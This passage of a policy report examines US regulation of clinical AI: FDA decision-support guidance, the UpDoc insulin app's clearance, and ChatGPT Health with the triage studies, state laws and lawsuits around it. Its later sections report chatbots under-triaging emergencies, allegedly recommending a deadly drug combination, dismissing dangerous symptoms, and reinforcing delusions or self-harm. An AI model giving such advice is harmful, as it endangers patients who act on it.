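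The FDA's first final guidance on the exemption, issued in September 2022 after drafts in 2017 and 2019, was strict. The National Law Review noted that the agency had dropped the draft's category of decision support devices for which it would not enforce the rules. The FDA also treated software that gives a risk score or a probability of disease as a device. To qualify for the exemption, software had to offer a list of options rather than one answer. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to invent artificial choices.

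Industry objected strongly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee. They argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. They had a reasonable case against requiring a list of options, since a doctor who asks a colleague for a recommendation usually wants one answer.

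The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. It still considers software that gives a single specific output to fail the third criterion, but it now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers must judge for themselves whether their products qualify.

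The clinic's drug recommender from the first section is probably not a device if it gives the doctor a ranked list of blood pressure drugs and the guidelines behind the ranking. If it recommends only an ACE inhibitor, it is a device, and enforcement discretion should apply only if no other drug would be appropriate. Many patients with high blood pressure could appropriately take any of several drugs. The same is often true of patients with infections, yet the FDA chose an antibiotic program as an example, so it may intend to apply the condition loosely.

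The FDA still counts urgency against software, but under a different criterion. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that the agency dropped this reading but still considers urgency under the fourth. Enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion, so urgent software cannot benefit from it. A program that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future may escape enforcement, but the same program would not if it predicted trouble within 24 hours. Sepsis tools usually predict hours ahead, so they remain devices.

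The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for more than minor revisions. They quote the FDA commissioner as saying that this guidance and a revised policy on wellness products were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Later changes in 2026 were small. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions, and in September its website still listed the January version as final. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency had also withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices.

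### Can the doctor really check?

The fourth criterion matters most, because under it the doctor's review of each recommendation replaces the FDA's review of the product. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag missing data and help the doctor understand how its logic applies to each patient.

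Two of the FDA's examples show that a vague description is not enough for the exemption. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It doesn't qualify because the doctor can't see which variables drove the suggestion or whether the training patients resembled the doctor's own patient. The other program ranks depression treatments using published studies. It doesn't qualify because it neither supplies the full studies nor identifies those that best match the patient.

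These demands are sensible, but they concern what the maker discloses, and a doctor may not read any of it. The statutory criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a product can meet it even if most users accept its advice after a glance. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A company that considers its product exempt does not have to submit anything, so it judges its own compliance unless the FDA investigates.

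Automation bias makes this gap more serious. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Clinicians could easily have made the second kind of error with the 47 patients the Epic model missed. The agency believes the bias gets worse under time pressure, but the only evidence it cites is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, which is thin support for a rule about how doctors use modern AI, even if the rule is right. The FDA lists overreliance as a health risk of authorised sepsis tools and requires their makers to test for it with users, but it has no equivalent requirement for exempt software.

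The hospital studies can't show how often doctors over-rely on sepsis alerts, and reliance may distort the studies' results. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as possibly infected if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A doctor who believes a false alert may order both, which can make the false alert look like a correct prediction. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new version, which is reassuring, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

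Doctors can also trust software too little. With the second version of Epic's software, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Anyone who receives that many false alarms will start dismissing alerts, including some correct ones. A doctor who dismisses a correct alert may later have to defend that choice in a malpractice suit.

A system that reasons better than the doctor using it is harder to check. The doctor can still confirm that the patient's potassium is high, or that a cited guideline contains the advice attributed to it, without being able to match the system's overall judgement. Bayesian Health's product draws on 115 patient parameters and shows a summary of the factors that may have contributed to a flag. A doctor can confirm that each factor is present, but that doesn't show whether the algorithm combined them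 correctly.

Suppose a future system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95 of 100 cases, and a doctor who reviews its answers overrules ten. Even if the doctor catches all five errors, the other five reversals make correct answers wrong, so the total stays at 95. If the doctor catches only two errors, the total falls to 89, and patients are worse off than without the review. The doctor could avoid this by overruling the system very rarely, but that would mean relying primarily on its recommendations, which the fourth criterion is supposed to prevent.

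The criterion therefore fits software whose reasoning a doctor can reproduce, such as a program that matches a patient to a published guideline. It fits much less well as systems improve, because doctors have less reason to use independent judgement when a system is more accurate. For highly accurate systems, it would be more useful to test whether doctors using the software get better results than doctors or the software alone, but the exemption doesn't require this.

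### The case for the exemption and the case against

Supporters of the exemption can point out that most decision support software does routine tasks, such as warning that two drugs interact, reminding a doctor that a patient is due for a vaccination, or finding the relevant guideline. If each of these functions needed FDA clearance, small developers might give up and hospitals would wait longer for useful tools. Delay can harm patients, and Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Supporters can also argue that a licensed clinician makes the final decision and is responsible for it, as when a doctor consults a textbook, which the FDA doesn't review either.

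The history of the Epic model gives them some support. Without relying on FDA clearance, outside researchers exposed its weaknesses, and Epic released a better version the following year that hospitals could tune to their own patients.

But the correction was slow and incomplete. The first version had been in use for about three years when the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it four years later. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally. A small hospital may have no statisticians to do this, and its doctors can't infer a 33% sensitivity from the alerts they see, because missed patients don't trigger any. Singh called for more regulatory oversight after the 2021 study. So did the chief executive of Prenosis, who told MedTech Dive that such tools should not be on the market without outside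 validation, though the company stood to gain if its competitors needed authorisation.

The case against exempting software is stronger for sepsis alerts than for drug interaction warnings, because a doctor can check an interaction in a minute but can't look up whether a sepsis score of 6 is right for a particular patient. The only way to find out how often the score is wrong is to study thousands of patients. The FDA currently interprets the law as not exempting sepsis alerts, which is the correct result, but mainly because the alerts are urgent. A program that combines just as many weak signals to predict a patient's risk over the next year could escape enforcement, even though its errors would take much longer to notice.

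## The first cleared device with a patient-facing language model

The exemption for decision support covers only software that advises health care professionals. UpDoc gives insulin instructions directly to patients, so its maker, also called UpDoc, needed the FDA's permission to sell it. The agency cleared the product on 23 December 2025 for prescription use in adults with type 2 diabetes. In June 2026 the company announced it as the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (UpDoc, 2026).

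Patients who start insulin usually begin on a low dose, which someone must adjust in small steps. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages organs over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which can kill within hours. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that clinicians typically make these adjustments at visits three to six months apart, and that most patients on insulin end up with a suboptimal dose.

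### From a reading to a dose

The best public account of the product is the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. UpDoc consists of a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application, which has a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service. One exchange might go as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The clinician enters a plan in the portal. It specifies a long-acting insulin, a starting dose of 20 units, a maximum of 40 and a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for blood sugar before breakfast. The adjustment rule is to add 2 units if the average of the last three readings is above the target.
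2. The patient tells the app, by voice or text, that this morning's reading was 150.
3. The Conversation Service records 150 as a reading before breakfast, along with any meals, symptoms and insulin doses that the patient mentions.
4. The Clinical Service averages 150 with the two earlier readings, 146 and 142. The result, 146, is above the target, so the rule gives a new dose of 22 units.
5. The app tells the patient to take 22 units. The clinician can see the whole history in the portal.

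The FDA's summary states that the application computes doses from the clinician's parameters, but it doesn't explain how the two services divide the work.

The clearance letter and the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published together, describe several limits. Each dose change is at most 20% by default, although the clinician can set a different limit. The dose can rise every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

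Neither summary describes a clinician approving each new dose. UpDoc is therefore autonomous in the same narrow way as an insulin pump, and it avoids most of the licensing questions that Utah's AI prescribing pilots raise.

### The company's broader claims

The FDA's public summary names no language model. Information about the language model comes from the company and press reports. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, cites a 2024 report that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. Nothing public shows which model the cleared version contains.

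Innolitics was not sure that the June announcement referred to the December clearance, since the company might have obtained a second one. Two law firm publications, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, have since treated the two as the same clearance, which is the likelier reading.

The announcement also covers much more than the clearance. UpDoc says AI agents adjust medications, facilitate laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams. The FDA documents cover insulin instructions and a few related messages, such as advice to eat something sweet or contact the clinician. Some of the other functions may not need FDA review, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the agency has assessed them.

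### Clearance as a calculator

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, with Hygieia's d-Nav System as its predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and decided it in 85 days. The agency had taken 202 days to decide on d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes.

Both products fall under a regulation written for a different kind of device. Its text, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 868.1890*, describes a calculator of normal lung-function values "based on empirical equations". The FDA also files drug-dose calculators under it. The regulation places these devices in Class II but, unlike the regulation for IDx-DR, has no detailed list of special controls.

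A stricter regulation was available. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) created a device type for software that recommends insulin changes using data that include readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. Makers of these devices must supply "robust data" showing that the recommendations are clinically valid and that users understand them. UpDoc can also take readings from a continuous monitor, so it arguably fits this description. The FDA doesn't explain in its summary why it applied the older regulation, but the obvious reason is that d-Nav was chosen as the predicate.

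D-Nav had a predicate of its own, My Insulin Doser, which ran on a website, a PC or Palm Pilot. Innolitics' *d-Nav System* reproduces the comparison between those two products, and UpDoc's summary continues the chain:

| | My Insulin Doser | d-Nav (2019) | UpDoc (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Mouse, keyboard or keypad | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, voice, chat or connected device |
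| Largest single dose change | 20% | 20%, or 30% for some increases | 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise |
| How often the dose can rise | Daily | Weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, set by the clinician |

The way patients supply the facts changed a great deal along the chain, with only modest changes to the dosing arithmetic. UpDoc's summary lists voice and chat among the key differences from d-Nav and concludes that the product raises no new safety or effectiveness issues. The FDA's own table lists only one difference, the range of supported insulins. The agency had earlier expected generative AI to raise new safety questions, but its summary doesn't discuss why UpDoc raised none.

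In usability studies, patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks without errors that could compromise safety. The other evidence was a software file covering design, testing, hazards and cybersecurity, in the detail the FDA expects when a failure could seriously hurt someone. The summary marks clinical studies "not applicable", and D-Nav's 510(k) had not included clinical trial data either.

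### The Stanford trial

UpDoc says its platform follows a "landmark clinical trial" at Stanford. In that trial, Nayak and colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a voice program on an Amazon smart speaker. Each day the program asked patients about their blood sugar and insulin, then applied a rule chosen by each patient's clinician. The study's second author, Sharif Vakili, is now UpDoc's chief executive.

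After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using the program had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the program and more than 56 days without it. The program adjusted each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times in usual care, so much of the benefit probably came from changing the dose more often.

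The trial supports the general idea of adjusting insulin at home by a fixed rule, but it is not evidence for UpDoc as cleared. The trial's program ran on Amazon's Alexa, and the trial ended before UpDoc's reported language models, the new part of the product, were in use. The program handled one daily dose of long-acting insulin, whereas UpDoc supports 14 insulin products, including fast-acting ones taken with meals, for which a wrong dose can do harm within hours. All the participants spoke English.

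The trial was also far too small to establish safety. None of the 16 patients using the program had severe hypoglycaemia, but that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks. The company's 510(k) summary doesn't rely on the trial and states that "No clinical testing was performed." Press coverage has blurred the distinction between the trial and the cleared device. For example, Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents the trial's results as findings about UpDoc's technology.

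### Changes the FDA approved in advance

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan. The maker does not have to file a new application for each change the plan covers, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). For a cleared device, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires that the device be safe and effective without the changes and that it remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

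The FDA's summary announces six categories of change for UpDoc but lists only five, the same number as in the company's summary:

- **Default settings and clinical definitions.** The company could change how many readings go into an average, the highest dose that a clinician can configure, or what the system recognises as a symptom of hypoglycaemia.
- **Insulin products.** It could add newly approved insulins and update dose ranges to match clinical guidelines.
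- **Dosing features.** It could add calculations that adjust a mealtime dose for the carbohydrates in the meal.
- **Interface.** It could redesign screens or add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
- **Data entry.** It could accept existing types of data from new sources, such as Apple's HealthKit or another glucose monitor.

The updated software must pass every automated test, and clinical experts must review the changes. Imported data must exactly match the values a patient would have typed. Above all, the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs and settings always produce the same dose. UpDoc therefore can't use the plan to let a language model choose doses. That change would need a new clearance, and selling the changed device without one would be illegal.

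Deterministic software is predictable and easier to test, but its rules can still be wrong. A higher dose ceiling or a narrower definition of hypoglycaemia could hurt patients even if the software applies it consistently. The plan relies on the company's own tests and reviewers to prevent that.

None of the five categories expressly covers replacing the language model, the change most particular to this kind of product. AI companies regularly retire old models, so UpDoc will probably have to consider a replacement soon. It would first have to judge for itself whether the new model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it would need a new 510(k). The language category is also ambiguous, because translating the app's instructions into Mandarin is routine, but understanding a patient who reports a reading in Mandarin is a new technical task with its own error rate.

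Congress did prevent one kind of drift, in which updates that the FDA never reviewed individually become the baseline for a competitor's product. Under the U.S. Code, the competitor can use as its predicate only the version of the device that existed before any planned changes.

### What fixed rules give up, and what can still go wrong

Separating conversation from dosing protects patients from a language model's best-known fault, making things up. Even if the model is wrong about how insulin works, the Clinical Service still follows the clinician's rule.

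The drawback is that the system can't use any medical judgement the model has. Suppose a patient mentions starting steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar. A good doctor would expect the readings to rise, then fall when the course ends. UpDoc would raise the dose according to the rule, then lower it after the readings dropped. A better language model might make the conversation smoother and the records more accurate, but it would not improve the treatment plan.

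Other dosing software already needs less from the clinician. In September 2026, *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (DreaMed Diabetes, 2026) announced an app that recommends insulin doses to patients without requiring clinicians to configure the initial insulin settings. But the app gets its readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which avoids the main weakness of UpDoc's design.

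That weakness is the recording of facts. Innolitics also says the greatest risk from the language model is that it extracts the wrong information. Suppose a patient correctly reports a blood sugar of 60, which is too low, but the Conversation Service records 160. The system might then fail to reduce the dose or advise the patient to eat something sweet, both of which it could do with the correct number. It would also count the reading towards a dose increase, even though the Clinical Service had applied its rule correctly.

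Missing a symptom could be just as dangerous, because the safety lock works only if the software recognises that the patient has reported one. The model might interpret "I've hardly eaten since Tuesday" as a symptom, a fact about meals or small talk.

Several features limit the damage. A connected meter can send readings without any conversation, and the clinician sets a maximum dose. The 20% default limits each change but not a series of them, so three full increases in a row would take a patient from 20 units to almost 35. A single misheard number is unlikely to cause that, but a model that repeatedly misunderstands one patient's accent might.

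The public summaries don't include an error rate for the Conversation Service or indicate whether the app repeats a number back to the patient for confirmation, which would be a simple and effective safeguard. Even if the company tested 300 spoken readings and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a patient who checks in daily would have three or four wrong entries a year.

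### Two views of the clearance

Many lawyers and consultants regard UpDoc as a model for others. Digital Health Insights quotes the Nixon Law Group, which called the clearance a "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that needs no new regulatory process. Under this approach, a developer chooses one narrow task, keeps the language model in the interface and puts the medical decision in rules that engineers can test exhaustively. McGuireWoods is more cautious and says later clearances will depend on what each product does. These firms advise companies that want clearance, so they have a reason to welcome an easy route. Still, the reasoning is sound, because regulators know how to check a dose calculator and patients get adjustments in days that might otherwise take months.

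The opposing view is that the predicate route let a new technology through with very little scrutiny. The FDA compared a product that talks with patients to one with a keypad, which the agency had compared to one that ran on a Palm Pilot. The 510(k) process never required a trial showing that patients who talk to the software get the right dose.

The blueprint argument is convincing about the design but much weaker about the evidence. A full clinical trial may have been unnecessary, since doctors have long adjusted insulin by simple rules. But the company could have asked several hundred patients with different accents to report thousands of readings and symptoms, then published how often the software recorded them wrongly. IDx had to measure how much its results varied between operators, and a patient's speech is a comparable source of variation. UpDoc may have given the FDA such data in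 its confidential software file, but the doctors who prescribe the product can't see that file.

The question will become more pressing because UpDoc can now serve as a predicate itself. Steptoe expects later companies to hand the model "a little more of the decision" with each new product. UpDoc is already working on a more ambitious product, an AI agent for patients with heart failure. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose the company in September 2026 as one of three teams to build such an agent. In UpDoc's version, a rules system written by clinicians will check every action the agent proposes against approved protocols.

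In the insulin product the rules determine the dose, but in the heart failure project they will only block actions that the protocols forbid. If a protocol allows either raising or lowering a patient's diuretic dose, depending on symptoms, either change could pass the check, and the patient's safety would depend on the model choosing correctly.

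## General-purpose chatbots that give health advice

UpDoc needed FDA clearance to tell patients how much insulin to take. ChatGPT will discuss insulin, chest pain or almost any other medical subject, and OpenAI sells it without FDA authorisation.

OpenAI estimated in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, its 7 January 2026 announcement of a dedicated health feature, that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. By July, its estimate was more than 300 million. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* reports a survey in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier.

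The health feature lets users connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, so that ChatGPT can take their test results and prescriptions into account. Only a small group had access at first, but on 23 July OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that it was opening the feature to US adults, including free users. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users can use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its strongest model for health. Anthropic announced a similar product, Claude for Healthcare, four days after OpenAI's January launch, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

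### How a health chatbot stays outside device law

Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, so a chatbot company's first step is to deny a medical purpose. OpenAI said in its launch statement that the health feature "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and repeated this on its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, in autumn 2026. It describes uses such as understanding a test result, preparing for an appointment and planning exercise. Law360 reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits people from using its products for medical advice that requires a professional licence.

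The second step is to present the product as an aid to healthy living. Congress already keeps healthy-lifestyle software out of device law, and the FDA goes somewhat further in *General Wellness* (2026), a policy it revised on 6 January, the day before OpenAI's launch. The agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device, or to enforce device rules if it is one. To qualify, a product must meet two conditions:

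1. **Its maker intends it only for general wellness.** This can mean helping with sleep, fitness, weight or stress without mentioning disease. It can also mean encouraging healthy habits that may reduce the risk of a chronic disease, or help people live well with one, if experts generally accept the connection.
2. **It is low risk.** A product fails if it pierces the skin, if a surgeon implants it, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

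A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime easily fits this policy. But if a user taking an ACE inhibitor shares a lab report showing dangerously high potassium and asks what it means, a good answer would name the problem, explain that the drug may be contributing and tell the user to get emergency care. That is guidance about treating a medical condition, which goes well beyond general wellness.

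The policy is especially strict about wellness products that estimate readings such as blood pressure from a sensor. These products may suggest that the user see a professional, but they may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can send an update when it detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data. If the FDA applied the same limits to those updates, ChatGPT could not tell a worried user that the trend was abnormal, what disease might explain it or how to treat it.

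The wellness policy therefore covers only some of what a health chatbot does. For the rest, OpenAI depends on its disclaimer and on the FDA's reluctance to intervene. In January 2026 FDA commissioner Marty Makary told Fox News that the agency would not shut down something like ChatGPT or Google over one inaccurate result (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He also said the agency would guard against major safety concerns. A television interview does not bind the FDA, so OpenAI has less protection than an authorisation or even a written enforcement policy would give it.

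### The argument that ChatGPT Health is already a device

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, rejects the disclaimer because the test of intended use is objective. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about their symptoms. The essay argues that if the company omits guardrails that would stop users from seeking a diagnosis, the omission is part of the design and so is evidence of intent.

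That last step is the weakest, because a company can fail to block a use without intending it. Search engines don't block medical questions either. OpenAI's account of its design is better evidence of intent. In January the company said that doctors had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and that it graded the model on whether it directed people to the right level of care. Deciding how urgently a person needs care is triage, which nurses do in emergency departments, and a company that trains and tests a product for triage probably intends it for that use.

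Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular general-purpose models would stay within the FDA's rules when asked to. They gave the models a range of clinical scenarios, with examples of answers that would keep software outside the agency's definition of a device, and repeated each combination of inputs five times because the answers varied. Both models still readily gave the kind of specific advice that the FDA treats as a device function. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that this was especially common in time-critical scenarios. Some of the advice would have suited an untrained bystander, but some suited only a trained professional.

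The legal question remains open, because the definition depends on the maker's intent and the researchers were testing whether they could induce such output. But their results show that a written instruction is a poor way to keep a general model inside a regulatory category. A company that wants to rely on its disclaimer would need much stronger technical limits, which would make the product less useful.

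Some commentators think the FDA should not regulate health chatbots. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that mental health chatbots are not devices because they offer general coping skills, make no claim to treat a particular condition and do not tailor medical interventions to the user. That description is fair for a simple meditation app but poorly fits a product whose main selling point is that it reads the user's medical records before answering.

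The argument for calling the connected health feature a device is therefore fairly strong. It is weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI also sells for writing emails and computer code. The FDA has not made this distinction. Rachel Sher, a lawyer Law360 interviewed about a suit against OpenAI, expected that the court would have to decide whether the chatbot's purpose was medical advice or more general guidance.

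### What independent tests found

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of the health feature so far. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport, which produced 960 responses. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three doctors on the research team had independently set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

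Half of the scenarios had a single correct answer. On these, ChatGPT Health was correct for 93% of patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within two days. It did badly with the least and most urgent cases. It told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. In emergencies, it chose a less urgent option 52% of the time.

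That 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The results differed sharply between them:

| Emergency | Information supplied | Sent to the emergency department | Told to see a doctor in 24–48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 1 | 15 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and findings | 3 | 13 |
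| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and findings | 11 | 5 |

With asthma, the system identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it always recommended emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it can identify classic emergencies but not those that become dangerous as they develop. That is plausible, but two conditions are too few to show it, and ChatGPT Health may just have been bad at asthma.

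The forced choice may also have exaggerated the problem. In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot could recommend an appointment tomorrow and add that the patient should go to hospital if the inhaler stops helping. But real patients often leave out important details, whereas these scenarios were complete and clearly written.

A less publicised but equally worrying result concerns the banner that ChatGPT Health can display to direct people to a suicide crisis line. When a 27-year-old patient reported thinking about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in none of the 16 based on symptoms and normal laboratory results, even though those results have no bearing on the danger. Only four of 14 versions of other suicidal scenarios triggered the banner. It was also more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients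 who had, when it should be the reverse.

The study appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so its error rates may not apply to the current product. A later blinded test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put respiratory questions to three newer models. Of 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two studies used different questions, so the results don't prove that OpenAI fixed the earlier fault, but ChatGPT's rate of 8% is much lower than the 52% in the February study.

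If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users described an emergency, even an 8% error rate would give 24,000 people a week advice that was not urgent enough. Some of them would have stayed at home without a chatbot too, so comparisons with human judgement are important.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two chatbots on about 1,500 children in hospital, using doctors' assessments as the standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o, an older model, agreed with the doctors in 76.1% of cases, nurses in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. Chatbots can evidently do very well at triage in some settings, but the gap between the two models was larger than the gap between ChatGPT and the nurses, so results for one product are little guide to how another will perform.

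Triage in a hospital also differs from a conversation at home, where the patient has to decide what to mention and what to do with the answer. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, which the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites against OpenAI, tested how well ordinary people do with chatbots. According to the complaint, people using AI reached the wrong diagnosis just as often as people working it out for themselves. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the AI advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

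Florida presents this as evidence of danger, but one could equally read it as evidence that chatbots did no worse than the alternative. Either way, a model's score on carefully written cases is a poor guide to how much it helps the public. To measure that, a regulator would have to test people using the product.

### State laws on impersonation and therapy

When the FDA does not review these chatbots, most legal limits on them come from the states. The Petrie-Flom Center essay counts more than 200 AI chatbot statutes across 48 states, most of them narrow laws on transparency, consumer protection or child safety. Their future is uncertain because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

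California's AB 489, in force since the start of 2026, bars AI products from using wording or design features that suggest they hold a medical licence, according to the health innovation site Cure. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee" would be an obvious target. The law addresses a real deception, but a chatbot can comply by stating that it is an AI and then give the same advice. Patients may still trust the chatbot because it seems knowledgeable.

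Illinois and Nevada passed stricter laws on mental health care in 2025. Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars those professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently. Nevada prohibits AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from supplying systems programmed specifically to provide it. These laws regulate what AI does as well as how companies describe it, but they are easiest to apply to products sold as therapists. A company whose general chatbot comforts a depressed user can argue that it never offered therapy, much as OpenAI argues that it never offered diagnosis.

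Older medical licensing laws might cover more of the advice these chatbots give. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, warning that some chatbot conversations might break state laws, such as those against practising medicine without a licence (Mint, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among 13 AI companies told to fix ‘harmful’ AI*).

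Private plaintiffs are now testing that theory. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT recommended a dose of Xanax to take with kratom, a herbal drug, without warning that the combination could kill. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* identifies the model as GPT-4o and lists claims for defective design and failure to warn. Those claims raise the question of whether software is a product. The parents also allege unlicensed practice of medicine and, according to Dataconomy (2026), want the court to halt ChatGPT Health.

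Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July, the day before it opened the health feature to US adults. Winters had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells. He alleges that the chatbot stopped recommending a doctor and told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous" (Small, 2026, *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*). He later went to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not designed to replace professional care (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

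### The attorneys general sue

Consumer-protection law lets states sue chatbot companies without proving that a chatbot is a medical device. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint expressly makes no federal claims, so Florida only has to prove that OpenAI misled or unfairly harmed consumers.

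On health, the state alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT to help manage their care without disclosing that it can be wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI knew Americans were using the chatbot to make health decisions and kept promoting it for that purpose, with fatal results in Nelson's case. The same posts could help the FDA prove a medical intended use if it ever tried to. OpenAI can point to its disclaimers and to its July announcement, which warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and urged users to discuss medical decisions with a professional, although Florida had already sued by then.

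Eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves or others. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, and that no court has found the allegations to be true.

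OpenAI's reply mostly concerned children. According to McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, a spokesman said the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. The timing may also help OpenAI, which introduced a version for teenagers in August. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then.

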